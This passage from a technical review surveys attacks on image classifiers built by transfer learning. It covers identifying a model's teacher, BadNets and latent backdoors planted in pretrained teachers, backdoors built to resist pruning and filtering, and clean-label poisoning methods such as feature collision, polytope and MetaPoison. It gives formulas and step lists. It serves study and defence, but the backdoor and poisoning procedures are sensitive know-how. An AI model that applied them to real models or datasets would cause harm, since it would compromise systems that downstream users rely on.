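The method needs few queries if the attacker can accept an occasional mistake. Complete accuracy took 700 queries, close to the number NIST gives for an ordinary black-box attack that needs no teacher. But an attacker needs to identify a student's teacher only once and can then prepare any number of pictures offline. The pairs for one teacher also work on every other student built from it.

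When the student model returns its probabilities, the 2018 method remains a good choice. Chen and colleagues compared it with their own method on 42 student models and found theirs competitive once it used more than 10 pairs per candidate.

### Where label-only identification fails

The 100% figure applies only when the right teacher is on the attacker's list. For 18 students built from GoogLeNet, which was not on the list, the method correctly gave no answer 13 times and named a wrong teacher five times. It also wrongly named a teacher for five of 36 models trained from scratch.

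These errors matter most for the defensive use that Chen and colleagues propose, in which the owner of a teacher model checks whether somebody has built a forbidden student model from it. A wrong identification could lead the owner to accuse an innocent company, whereas an attacker would only waste some effort.

The basic experiments also assumed that the attacker knew how many of the teacher's layers the student had kept. When the researchers dropped that assumption, they still identified the teacher of every student that had discarded the last block of layers. For students that had discarded the last two blocks, they were right in 83 of 126 cases. Early-layer features look similar in many networks, so it is harder to identify a teacher from them.

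Fine-tuning the copied layers generally made identification harder, especially for students of ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121, where the best candidate stood out much less. Chen and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, a step in these three networks that rescales features using their average and spread in the training data. Fine-tuning on new pictures updates those averages and can shift the features considerably.

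When the researchers fine-tuned four or five blocks, they used a learning rate one hundredth of the rate they used for three or fewer. They suggested that the lower rate could explain why accuracy sometimes recovered even though more weights were free to change. This fits the explanation Wang and colleagues gave for the PyTorch student.

The method also produced false matches. A student trained on handwritten digits may give a photograph and a noisy picture the same label only because it recognises nothing in either. One digit student built from VGG19 gave both images the same label in 86% of the pairs made for AlexNet. With random noise in place of photographs, the method identified the teachers of only 82 of the 126 students, using 100 pairs per candidate teacher.

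The stricter rule in the table deals with this by removing the most common label from the matching pairs and accepting the answer only if at least seven matches remain. In all the tests with known teachers, every answer that passed was correct, but some students were left without an answer. In the random-noise test, only 41 of the 126 passed.

Chen and colleagues derive K = 7 from a probability argument. If the student's answers are unrelated to the features, any label other than the most common one has a probability of at most one half, so a particular run of K matches on such labels has a probability of at most (1/2)ᴷ. With K = 7 this is about 0.8%, and they conclude that the attacker can be 99% confident of avoiding a wrong answer against a random classifier.

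The conclusion doesn't follow, because (1/2)ᴷ limits the probability of one exact sequence of answers, not the probability of at least seven such matches among many pairs. If a two-class model answered by tossing a coin, about 50 of 100 pairs would match, and more than 20 of those would carry the less common label. The model would easily pass this rule, though the 75% threshold would still reject it. The rule is useful against a student that gives nearly everything one label, but the evidence for it is the test results, not the 99% figure.

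Telling an altered teacher from the original was even harder. Chen and colleagues planted backdoors in copies of clean teachers, then built students from both the copies and the originals. They identified the correct teacher for 19 of 27 students with backdoored teachers and 15 of 27 with clean ones. The backdoored teachers started from the clean teachers' weights, so their features were probably very similar.

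Chen and colleagues used the identified teacher to copy a student's behaviour, and the copies were better when they started from the right teacher. They didn't use it to make the students misclassify pictures, so no experiment in their paper combines label-only identification with feature imitation, although nothing obvious prevents an attacker from combining the two.

### Object detectors and traces of pretraining data

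Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had meanwhile extended the idea to object detectors, which locate objects in a picture and give each a label and a confidence score. Many detectors use a public image classifier as their first layers. In *The Cost of Learning from the Best*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference in March 2019, Wei, Zhang and colleagues proposed a way to identify that classifier.

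For each popular classifier, the researchers made pictures that pushed the outputs of one of its late layers towards a single value, then sent them to the detector. A drop in the detector's score for the object suggested that the classifier was its teacher. In their example, the score for a cat fell from 0.89 to 0.41. They then used the likely teacher to make further pictures, which evaded detection 33% of the time with two queries and 86% with up to 100.

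The talk gives much weaker evidence than the two papers. In the Black Hat Asia abstract, the speakers announced a demonstration against a commercial provider, but the slide with the evasion rates doesn't include the name of a service or the number of test pictures. The slides also include no test on detectors whose teacher models the researchers already knew.

Later work by two of the speakers also shows why a drop in score doesn't by itself identify the teacher. In *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019) made similar pictures from two different public networks and sent them to Google Cloud Vision, Google's hosted image-recognition service. On 100 pictures, the service's top label matched its original answer for only 23% with one network and 25% with the other. Such pictures can therefore disrupt a service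 almost equally well whichever network they come from.

*FBI* (2022) showed that ordinary, unaltered images are enough to identify which known model, or which variant of one, is behind a closed service. Such queries would be harder for a service to notice than noise-like pictures. The experiments covered more than 1,000 ImageNet classifiers, but not students with new classes.

*Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (2025) addresses full fine-tuning, where the 2018 fingerprint fails. It tests whether a classifier's teacher learned from a particular dataset, using only the probabilities the classifier returns. The experiments fine-tuned all of a ResNet50 classifier, pretrained on ImageNet, for new tasks. After as many as 200 epochs on one ten-class task, the test still detected ImageNet, with p-values of 0.001 or lower against a threshold of 0.05. Every classifier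 in these fine-tuning tests came from ImageNet, so they don't measure the method's false-alarm rate.

The method identifies the teacher's pretraining data but not its weights, which limits its use for feature imitation. It would return the same result for all seven of Chen and colleagues' candidates, because all seven were pretrained on ImageNet.

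## Backdoors planted in image teachers, 2017–2020

Feature imitation leaves the teacher model unchanged, and the attacker has to prepare every picture separately. An attacker who can alter the teacher before customers download it could instead plant a backdoor and use one trigger on any number of pictures. This is difficult because the customer discards the teacher's output layer, including the class the backdoor was supposed to produce, and trains the remaining layers on clean pictures. In 2017 researchers showed that a backdoor could partly survive this process, and by 2019 others had designed one that starts to work only when the customer trains the student.

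### From American to Swedish traffic signs

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with a network that finds US traffic signs in a picture and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They pasted a small yellow square onto the signs in some of the training pictures, changed the labels of those pictures, and trained the network on the altered and clean pictures together. In one version, the square was meant to make the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs, and it did so 90.3% of the time. Average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained only on clean pictures, so an ordinary accuracy test would reveal very little. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

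In another version, the square led to a randomly chosen wrong label, and accuracy on pictures with the square fell to 1.3%. Gu and colleagues then used a backdoored US network as the teacher for a student that sorts Swedish signs into five types. They froze the convolutional layers and retrained the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures. For comparison, they built a second student from a teacher without a backdoor.

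| Teacher of the Swedish student | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The backdoor survived, but in a much weaker form. The trigger, a yellow square, lowered even the clean student's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, presumably because it covers part of the sign. With the trigger present, the backdoored teacher's student was 8.6 points less accurate than the clean student.

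To strengthen the effect, Gu and colleagues looked for units in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. They found three groups and multiplied the weights leading into them by a constant before building the student. The 25% loss of accuracy in the paper's abstract matches the version with a constant of 20, which scored 45.1% on triggered pictures, compared with 70.2% for a student without the backdoor. They report that this version lost 3% of its accuracy on clean pictures, but their own figures give 4.4 points. With a constant of 100, the loss was 13.3 points, which a customer would be more likely to notice.

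The attack on the Swedish student was also untargeted. The trigger disturbed the student's features, but the attacker couldn't choose which Swedish class the student would output, because the teacher had never been trained on those classes.

### Weak points in a download site

The attacker also has to get customers to use the altered teacher. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pretrained networks, which listed 39 models. Each model usually had a page with a SHA1 hash and a link to the weights, which were often stored on another server. A SHA1 hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes.

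An attacker could edit the Zoo's public wiki to add a backdoored model, or to point an existing entry at a page under the attacker's control. That page could list the correct hash for the backdoored file, so the file would pass a hash check. If the attacker instead broke into the server that stored the weights, or replaced them during an unencrypted download, the file would not match its listed hash. The Zoo's download script checked for this, but people who downloaded a file by hand might not.

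Gu and colleagues found 22 pages with no hash. The hash listed for the Network in Network model didn't match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. The researchers suspected that the model's author had updated the file and forgotten the hash, so the mismatch is evidence of careless checking, not of an attack. They recommended that repositories require digital signatures.

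In *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018) searched GitHub for machine-learning projects active in 2016. Of the 16,167 they found, 2,220 used at least one of five popular families of pretrained network.

### Altering the teacher for one chosen picture

Ji and colleagues wanted a fault that would survive the customer retraining every layer. In their attack, the trigger is a whole picture chosen in advance, such as the attacker's own face, rather than a pattern that works on any picture. The attacker slightly alters the teacher so that students built from it misclassify this picture, and then submits the picture unchanged.

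The attacker needs the chosen picture, x_s, and a reference picture from the desired class, x_t, but doesn't need to know the customer's data, classification layers or training method. The first step is to make noisy versions of both pictures that the original network still classifies correctly. The attacker then calculates a score for each feature i:

sᵢ = μᵢ / σᵢ,

where μᵢ is the feature's average over the noisy versions and σᵢ is its standard deviation. A feature that averages 8 with a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 16. One that also averages 8 but has a standard deviation of 4 scores only 2, so it probably matters less for recognising the picture. The features with the largest absolute scores form the sets I_s for the chosen picture and I_t for the reference picture.

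Next, the attacker calculates two numbers for every weight w in one layer of the teacher:

P(w) = Σ_{i in I_t} sᵢ(x_t) · ∂fᵢ(x_s)/∂w − Σ_{i in I_s} sᵢ(x_s) · ∂fᵢ(x_s)/∂w,

N(w) = Σ_{i in I_t} |sᵢ(x_t) · ∂fᵢ(x_t)/∂w|.

Here fᵢ(x) is the value of feature i for picture x. P estimates how far changing the weight would move the chosen picture towards the features of the reference picture and away from its own. N estimates how much the change would disturb the reference picture, and the attacker uses it as a rough guide to the damage to all other pictures. With the researchers' usual setting, the attacker changes only weights whose P has an absolute value in the top 5% for the layer and whose N is in the bottom 5%. The attacker repeats this until the chosen picture's features stop changing.

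The researchers tested this on a skin-cancer classifier that sorted pictures into three types of disease. Its teacher was Google's InceptionV3, and training could change every layer. The student gave the chosen picture the attacker's label in 98% of trials, and its accuracy on other skin pictures changed by only 0.3%. The success rate was still about 96% after 400 or more passes through the training data, and it was 97% in a face-recognition test with 500 people.

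In a test on speech recognition, the attack worked best when it altered a middle layer. Changes near the input had to be large and reduced accuracy, while fine-tuning easily removed changes near the output. The design of the student's new layers also affected the success rate, which fell to 80% when the skin student had an extra convolutional layer after the teacher's features.

Ji and colleagues attributed the attack's success to the size of modern networks, which have enough capacity to memorise one picture without treating others differently. This may also be why fine-tuning did so little, since training on clean pictures hardly changes the network's output for a picture outside the training set. As a defence, they added random noise to the teacher's weights. The largest amount they tried lowered the attack's success rate only to 88% and reduced the student's accuracy by 7.5%.

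The main limitation is that the attacker must know in advance almost exactly what picture the student will receive. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) likewise notes that a conventional trigger works on any input that carries it, whereas this attack seems to apply to only a few inputs. The skin-cancer attack could handle ten chosen pictures at once, and all ten succeeded in 90% of trials. It also worked on noisy versions of a picture, but those are much closer to the original than a new photograph of the same face would be.

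### Planting a latent backdoor

A latent backdoor gives the attacker a reusable trigger and a choice of target. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed planting a backdoor in a teacher model, aimed at a class that the teacher doesn't have. The backdoor does nothing until a customer builds a student model that includes this class. The slides for their talk at the CCS security conference, *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, describe a doctoral student who hears that her department will install face recognition and prepares a teacher model so that the future system will mistake her for her adviser.

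Earlier backdoors connected a trigger to an output label, which the customer discards. Yao and colleagues instead connected the trigger to the target's features at an internal layer, K_t, that the customer is likely to freeze. Their attack has five steps.

1. The attacker gives the teacher a new output layer that includes the target class, and retrains it on pictures of the target and of other people or objects of the same kind.
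2. The attacker searches for the trigger that makes other pictures look most like the target at layer K_t.
3. The attacker adjusts the teacher's weights until the features of pictures with the trigger match the target's features more closely.
4. The attacker puts the original output layer back, so the target no longer appears among the teacher's classes.
5. The attacker releases the teacher and recommends freezing at least the first K_t layers.

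In the second step, the attacker first chooses where the trigger goes. A mask m has the value 1 at the pixels that the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere. If Δ is the trigger's pattern, a picture x with the trigger is

A(x) = (1 − m) ∘ x + m ∘ Δ,

where ∘ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Let F(x) be the teacher's features for x at layer K_t. The attacker looks for the pattern that solves

minimise over Δ: Σₓ Σ_{x_t} D(F(A(x)), F(x_t)).

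The first sum covers all the attacker's pictures, and the second covers the pictures of the target. D is the mean squared difference between two sets of features. This attack resembles the feature-imitation attack of 2018, except that one small patch has to work on every picture and may be plainly visible.

The patch can't do this on an unaltered teacher well enough, so in the third step the attacker changes the teacher too. The attacker first finds the single set of features φ with the smallest total distance from the target pictures. Because D is a squared difference, φ is simply their average. The attacker then trains the weights to reduce

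ℓ(y, M(x)) + λ · D(F(A(x)), φ),

where M(x) is the teacher's output for a clean picture x, y is the picture's correct label, and ℓ is the usual training loss. The first term keeps the network accurate on clean pictures. The second moves every triggered picture towards the target's average features, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Optimising the trigger greatly increases the attack's success rate. In the traffic-sign test, Yao and colleagues also tried 100 random patterns as triggers, and all had success rates below 20%.

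### Why the backdoor can survive the customer's training

Yao and colleagues argue that the backdoor will very probably work in the student if the customer freezes at least the first K_t layers and includes the target class. The reasoning, as with feature imitation, is that the later layers receive nearly the same input for a triggered picture as for the target, so they should give both the same label. They conclude that the trigger will succeed as often as the student classifies ordinary pictures correctly.

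Here, however, the attacker aims at the average of several target pictures, and the student might not recognise the average. In a deep-layer feature extractor, this turns out not to be a problem. With the notation used earlier for the final layer's weights, the student gives features f the target's label a whenever

(w_a − w_r) · f + b_a − b_r > 0

for every rival class r. The left side is linear in f, so if each of several target pictures satisfies the inequality, their average does too. A student with several retrained layers offers no such guarantee, because the features it labels as the target can form a more complicated region.

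The other gap is that the match is only approximate, and the trigger can fail if the error is too large. The claim that the trigger succeeds as often as the student is accurate therefore doesn't follow, and one of the researchers' own results contradicts it. When they had only one picture of the target digit, the digit student was 97.5% accurate on clean pictures, but the trigger worked only 46.6% of the time. They had frozen every layer up to K_t, which preserves the match the attacker achieved in the teacher but can't improve it, so an imperfect match is the likely cause.

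### Results with many target pictures and with one

Yao and colleagues tested four tasks. In the digit task, the teacher recognised 0 to 4 and the student recognised 5 to 9. In the traffic-sign task, the teacher learned German signs and the student learned 17 types of US sign. Of the other two students, one recognised 65 faces and the other recognised 520 irises, and both used the VGG-Face network as their teacher. The trigger was a square in the bottom right corner that covered 4% of the picture.

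| Student's task | K_t, out of all layers | Target pictures | Success with all of them | Average success with one | Student's accuracy | Accuracy with a clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3 of 4 | 45 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 6 of 8 | 50 | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 14 of 16 | 45 | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 3 | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

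The accuracy figures are for students whose teachers were attacked using all the target pictures. These success rates are for targeted attacks, so they are far more serious than the loss of accuracy on Swedish signs. The attacker also needed few pictures of non-target classes. For faces, four pictures of each non-target person were enough for a 100% success rate.

With one target picture, the attack did worst on the small digit network. The researchers thought that larger networks' features can be adjusted more, so the attacker can still make triggered pictures match the target. If so, real teachers are more vulnerable than the digit network, because customers mostly choose large networks.

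Students trained from an infected teacher were less accurate at recognizing faces, a drawback that Yao and colleagues played down. They called the accuracy of students from infected and clean teachers "comparable", and they concluded on a slide from their talk that the attack doesn't compromise accuracy, directly above a table that includes a fall of 5.6 points for faces. Accuracy dropped from 97.4% to 91.8%, so the share of misclassified faces more than tripled, from 2.6% to 8.2%. With a single target picture, accuracy fell to 90.2%. Planting the backdoor one layer later reduced the loss to 3.4 points. A customer who tried both teachers would have a good reason to choose the clean one, but a customer with only the infected teacher might not know anything was wrong.

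Both of the researchers' measures apply to the student, so they don't show how well the infected teacher still performs its original task after the attacker retrains its inner layers and restores the old output layer. This matters especially for iris recognition, where the attacker retrains a face network on pictures of eyes. A customer who checked the teacher's advertised accuracy at recognizing celebrities might notice the damage.

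### Photographed targets, but no printed trigger

In the first tests, the attacker's target pictures came from the same collection as the customer's training data. Yao and colleagues then collected the target pictures separately, which is closer to what a real attacker would have to do.

For traffic signs, the researchers photographed stop signs on a US street with smartphones. The paper gives the number of photographs as 10 in one place and 16 in another. The trigger worked 100% of the time when they used all the photographs and 67.1% of the time when they used one. For irises, they cropped five pictures of the target's eyes from headshots found online. Eight volunteers photographed their own irises for the student's training data. The success rate was 90.8% with five pictures of the target and 77.1% with one.

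In the last test, the hypothetical attacker wants to be mistaken for a future US president but doesn't yet know who that will be. The researchers collected ten low-resolution headshots of each of nine politicians, and trained the student on frames from videos of members of Congress. When they targeted one politician, the trigger worked 99.8% of the time with ten headshots and 90.0% with a single headshot. When they planted backdoors for several politicians in the same teacher, the success rate stayed close to 100% for up to three politicians and fell to 60% for nine.

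These results show that the attacker doesn't need the customer's own pictures of the target, but not that the trigger works as a physical object. Yao and colleagues describe a driver's car misreading a sign with a small sticker on it, but they report no tests with a printed trigger. The photographs in their tests are of targets, and they added the trigger to digital pictures, always in the same corner and at the same size. A sticker on a real sign would change in size, angle and lighting as a car approached. *BadNets* tested a physical trigger, a Post-it note, but that test didn't involve transfer learning.

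The conference slides give the same success rates and accuracies as the preprint, including the loss of accuracy for faces, but differ in one small detail of the politician test. The slides list "grainy YouTube videos" as a source of target pictures. In the preprint, the targets came from Google Images and the student's training pictures came from high-resolution YouTube videos. In both versions, the attacker and the customer used different pictures.

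### Four defences against latent backdoors

Yao and colleagues tested four defences on the face task. The first was Neural Cleanse, a 2019 tool that tries to reconstruct a trigger for each of a model's classes and looks for a class that all pictures can be pushed into with an unusually small change. It can't find the backdoor in the teacher because the teacher lacks the target class. When the researchers ran it on the student, it reconstructed a trigger that looked very different from the real one. They suggested that the tool fails because it searches from the picture to the label, while their backdoor acts at an internal layer. But they don't report whether the tool still flagged the target class as suspicious, which would matter more to a customer than the trigger's appearance.

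Fine-Pruning, a defence from 2018, removes the neurons that contribute least on clean pictures and then retrains the network. The attack's success rate began to fall only after the defence had removed 25% of the neurons. According to the preprint, accuracy fell below 11.5%, which would make the student useless. The caption of the matching graph instead seems to describe a reduction of 11%, which would be a much smaller loss, though still a serious one.

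Blurring each picture before it reaches the student model can disrupt the trigger's carefully chosen pattern. But cutting the attack's success rate below 20% took so much blurring that accuracy on clean pictures fell below 65%.

Retraining more layers was the only defence that worked. With the backdoor at layer 14, the success rate fell to 0% if the customer retrained any earlier layer. According to the slides, retraining layer 14 itself is also enough, which makes sense because its weights help produce the features that the trigger has to match.

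The customer doesn't know which layer the attacker used, and retraining every layer takes more data. The face student had about 90 training pictures per person, and retraining more layers lowered its accuracy. Yao and colleagues suggested that a customer could simulate the attack on a downloaded teacher, find the earliest layer where it works, and retrain from that layer onward. In their tests, the attack worked well only at the last convolutional layer or later. They thought an attacker with more data and computing power might target an earlier layer.

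The 0% result comes from one task and one training method. A customer who unfreezes a layer but barely changes it, as happened with the 2018 PyTorch student model, may not get the same protection.

### Backdoors designed to resist defences

Fine-Pruning depends on the backdoor using neurons that clean pictures rarely activate. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who expects this defence, retraining, and a filter on incoming pictures. The attacker has the teacher but not its training data, and makes three changes to an ordinary backdoor.

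The first is to choose neurons that are likely to survive both retraining and pruning. Many neurons output zero unless their input is positive. If such a neuron stays at zero for every clean training picture, ordinary gradient training leaves its weights unchanged, because a small change to them would not affect the output. Retraining is therefore unlikely to alter a rarely active neuron much, but a pruning defence removes such neurons among the first. To balance these risks, the attacker removes neurons in batches, starting with the least active, and measures the accuracy after each batch. The attacker chooses the neurons that come up for removal while accuracy is between 90% and 70%, so that a defender would have to sacrifice a good deal of accuracy to remove them. The attacker also checks that their weights change little when the network trains on clean pictures.

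The second change concerns the trigger. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. If it has learned only from clean pictures, it tends to rebuild unusual ones badly, so a defender can use it to spot or damage a trigger. Wang, Nepal and colleagues searched for a trigger that minimises

0.7 · C₁ + 0.3 · C₂,

where C₁ measures how far the chosen neurons are from the strong activity the attacker wants, and C₂ measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the picture with the trigger.

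The third change is to prune the network before planting the backdoor. The attacker trains the backdoor into the neurons that remain, then restores the pruned ones. Because the backdoor doesn't depend on the restored neurons, it survives if the defender later prunes them. The attacker doesn't have the training data, so they make a substitute for each class by adjusting an average of public pictures until the teacher confidently assigns it to that class.

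The researchers tested the attack on medical data and on a face network. For the face network, they left out each change in turn to measure its contribution. They measured success on pictures from the network's original dataset and from an outside dataset.

| Version of the attack on faces | Defence | Success, original pictures | Success, outside pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three changes | as in the rows below | 95.4% | 98.0% |
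| Randomly chosen neurons | not specified | 48.2% | 72.1% |
| Trigger not designed for the autoencoder | Autoencoder | 0% | 0% |
| No pruning before planting | Pruning and retraining | 31.5% | 52.1% |

Each change helped a great deal, at least in these tests. The complete attack has identical success rates in all three comparisons, although different defences should affect it differently. The researchers may have reused one measurement, in which case the table is weaker evidence of how well the complete attack resists each defence.

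A separate pruning test is more informative. The defender had to remove more than 86% of the neurons to bring the attack's success rate from 95.4% to nearly zero, and accuracy on clean pictures fell below 20%. When the attack lacked the first and third changes, pruning cut its success rate to 10% and reduced accuracy by only 5%. An attacker who prepares for pruning can therefore make it reduce accuracy far too much to be usable.

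The paper's abstract says that the attack can "maintain the 98.4%" accuracy on clean images, measured relative to the original network's accuracy. The backdoored face network was about 74% accurate, compared with about 75% for the original.

It is less clear how well these backdoors survive transfer to a new task. The attacker in this paper starts with a target class that the network already has, and the description of the face experiment includes no student trained to recognise new people. The results are good evidence that a backdoor can resist pruning and input filtering, but weaker evidence that it would still produce the attacker's chosen class after a customer had replaced the output layer. Latent backdoors were designed to survive that replacement.

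## Poisoned training images and the tests on Google Cloud AutoML, 2018–2026

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker slips a few altered pictures into the customer's training data and doesn't need to tamper with the teacher. Each picture has the label a person would give it, so a customer who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. The attacker doesn't need access to the customer's systems either. It might be enough to post the pictures online and wait for a program that collects training data to pick them up.

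The attacker usually tries to make the finished model misclassify one picture, the target, chosen in advance and left unaltered. This suits situations where nobody can tamper with the input, such as a face-recognition check at a staffed security desk.

### Placing a poison next to the target

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) introduced the first method, feature collision, in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. The attacker alters a picture much as in the feature-imitation attack, but puts it into the customer's training set instead of sending it to the finished model.

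Suppose the attacker wants the student to classify a certain fish, t, as a dog. The attacker takes an ordinary picture of a dog, b, and looks for the picture x that solves

minimise ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²,

where f(x) stands for the teacher's features just before the final layer. The first term moves the picture's features towards those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to the original dog, and β sets the balance. The search alternates between a step that reduces the first term and a step that pulls the pixels back towards b.

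The poisoned image still looks like a dog, so the customer labels it "dog", but its features place it among the fish. Training the final layer then has to move the boundary between the two classes until the image falls on the dog side. The target fish has almost the same features, so it usually ends up on that side too. The tolerance calculated earlier for feature imitation also applies here, except that the margin is measured on the poisoned image.

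Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a student that used InceptionV3 as a deep-layer feature extractor and learned to distinguish dogs from fish using 900 ImageNet pictures of each. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with one poisoned image and a different test picture as the target (698 dogs and 401 fish). Every attack succeeded, and the student gave the wrong label with a median confidence of 99.6%. Its overall test accuracy, normally 99.5%, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and by 0.4 at most. An earlier method by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

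The researchers warned that a 100% success rate isn't typical. Their student had 2,048 weights to adjust and only 1,801 training pictures, so it could fit every picture, including the poisoned ones. A student with far more pictures than weights might misclassify the poisoned pictures, and the target would then probably keep its correct label. But small training sets are the main reason customers use transfer learning, so many students will have fewer pictures than weights. Adding a third class, cats, increased the number of both weights and pictures, and the attack still worked on all 100 targets the researchers tried.

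The attacker needs the teacher's weights but not the customer's data. Identifying the teacher is harder than in the 2018 attack, because the attacker has to prepare the poisoned images before the student exists and so can't test the student with fingerprint images. The attacker could guess the teacher or, if the customer retrains the model regularly, fingerprint an older version.

### Surrounding the target

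A poison that works on many possible teachers would make it less important for the attacker to guess the right one. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, found that feature collision tends to fail when the attacker doesn't have the victim's network, because two pictures with similar features in one network may have quite different features in another. They proposed surrounding the target with several poisons instead.

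The idea is easiest to see with only two features, u and v. Suppose the student's final layer gives a picture the score

s(u, v) = w₁u + w₂v + b

for the attacker's class, and assigns that class if the score is positive. Let two poisons have features (1, 0) and (3, 0), and let the target have features (2, 0). The target's score is

s(2, 0) = 2w₁ + b = ½(w₁ + b) + ½(3w₁ + b) = ½ s(1, 0) + ½ s(3, 0).

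If the student has learned to give both poisons a positive score, the target's score must be positive too, whatever the weights are.

Placing the poisons close to the target doesn't guarantee that a student that learns them will also accept the target. If the poisons move to (2.3, 0) and (2.5, 0), both are much closer to the target. A student that learns the score u − 2.2 classifies them correctly, with positive scores of 0.1 and 0.3, but rejects the target, with a score of −0.2.

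With more poisons, the target's features have to be a weighted average of the poisons' features, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The set of all such averages is called a convex polytope. Zhu and colleagues proved that if the target lies inside it, every linear classifier that gives all the poisons the same label will also give the target that label. If the target lies outside, some linear classifier will separate it from the poisons. The latent backdoor of 2019 relied on the same property of linear layers.

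To make the poisons work on an unknown network, the attacker trains several substitute networks and solves

minimise ½ Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(x_t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ φᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(x_t)‖².

Here φᵢ(x) is the features of picture x in substitute network i, x_t is the target, xⱼ is the j-th poison, and the cᵢⱼ are the averaging weights. A limit on how much each colour value can change keeps the poisons close to the original pictures. The attacker finds the best averaging weights for the current poisons, adjusts the poisons' pixels by one step, and repeats. Because the averaging weights can differ between networks, the target's features must lie among those of the poisons in every network, but their position relative to the poisons can vary. Zhu and colleagues also switched off random neurons during the search, so each step used a slightly different set of networks.

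The researchers tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small pictures in ten classes. The victim networks had already learned from 48,000 of these pictures, and the researchers then trained each final layer on another 500, including five poisoned ships. Each attack aimed to make the victim classify one particular frog as a ship, and they tried 50 frogs. Feature collision succeeded no more than half the time on any of the eight network designs, two of which were not among the substitutes. The polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more on most designs.

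Bullseye Polytope, a variant from 2020, aims to put the target in the middle of the polytope. In the example above, a target at (1.1, 0) also lies between the poisons at (1, 0) and (3, 0), but a small difference between the attacker's network and the customer's could put it outside. It would take a larger difference to move a target at (2, 0) outside.

### When the customer retrains every layer

The geometric argument holds only if the features stay fixed while the customer trains. Shafahi and colleagues tested the other case by retraining every layer of a small AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with one poisoned image, a frog altered so that its features resembled an airplane's. The final layer's decision boundary hardly moved. Instead, the earlier layers changed, which moved the poison's features back among those of the other frogs and left the target among the airplanes. In the InceptionV3 student,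 whose feature layers were frozen, a single poison had rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average.

To overcome this, the researchers used 50 poisons made from different frogs and overlaid each with a faint copy of the target. At 30% opacity, a pixel with a brightness of 100 in the frog and 200 in the airplane becomes 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 100, or 130. The overlay makes it hard for the network to separate all the poisons from the target. The attack succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes, and on 70% of those the network had classified with the least confidence. In another test, with birds as targets and dogs as poisons, it succeeded about 60% of the time. These poisons only loosely fit the term "clean label", since a person who looks closely may see a faint airplane over the frog.

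The polytope attack also almost always failed against full retraining when Zhu and colleagues applied it only to the last layer's features. When they surrounded the target at several layers at once, it succeeded more than 60% of the time against designs they had included among the substitutes. It still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, which they had left out.

Both groups retrained with low learning rates, 0.0001 or less, and the new pictures came from the same collection as the old ones. The features therefore probably changed fairly little, as seems to have happened in the fully fine-tuned PyTorch student of 2018. A customer's model might be harder to poison this way if its task differs more from the teacher's.

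### MetaPoison looks ahead in training

An attacker would ideally choose the poisons by their effect on the finished model. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, wrote this as two nested problems:

minimise over X_p: L_adv(x_t, y_adv; θ*(X_p)),

where θ*(X_p) = the weights θ that minimise L_train(X_c ∪ X_p; θ).

X_p stands for the poisoned images and X_c for the clean ones. The inner problem is the customer's ordinary training on both. The outer loss, L_adv, is low when the trained network gives the target x_t the attacker's label y_adv. Solving this exactly would require working back through an entire training run every time the attacker adjusted the poisoned images. Huang and colleagues instead looked only two training steps ahead, in five stages.

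1. The attacker trains 24 copies of a network and stops each after a different number of epochs.
2. Starting from each copy, the attacker simulates two more training steps on data that includes the poisons.
3. The attacker measures L_adv for the target in each resulting network and averages the results.
4. The attacker calculates how every pixel in the poisons affects this average, adjusts the pixels to reduce it, and trims any change that exceeds the limit.
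5. The attacker trains every copy for one more clean epoch, restarts the oldest from random weights, and returns to the second stage.

Poisons made with a single network worked only on that network at that point in its training. Using copies trained for different lengths of time makes the poisons work at any stage of training and from any starting weights. The researchers ran 60 rounds, which took about six hours of GPU time for 500 poisons.

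When they repeated the test in which Shafahi and colleagues had retrained every layer, 25 poisons among 50,000 pictures achieved a 100% success rate without the faint overlay. The poisons' features didn't coincide with the target's, so the attack must work differently from feature collision. On networks trained from random weights, with 1% of the data poisoned, it succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the network and the classes, while feature collision never succeeded.

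MetaPoison can also make a model fail to recognise something. Huang and colleagues give the example of people who submit altered photographs of themselves to a face-recognition system to avoid identification later. They tested the attack on images of birds and airplanes, not faces. When poisoned images made up 10% of the training set, the model misclassified the target bird in every trial and the target airplane in 95% of trials.

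### Witches' Brew matches gradients

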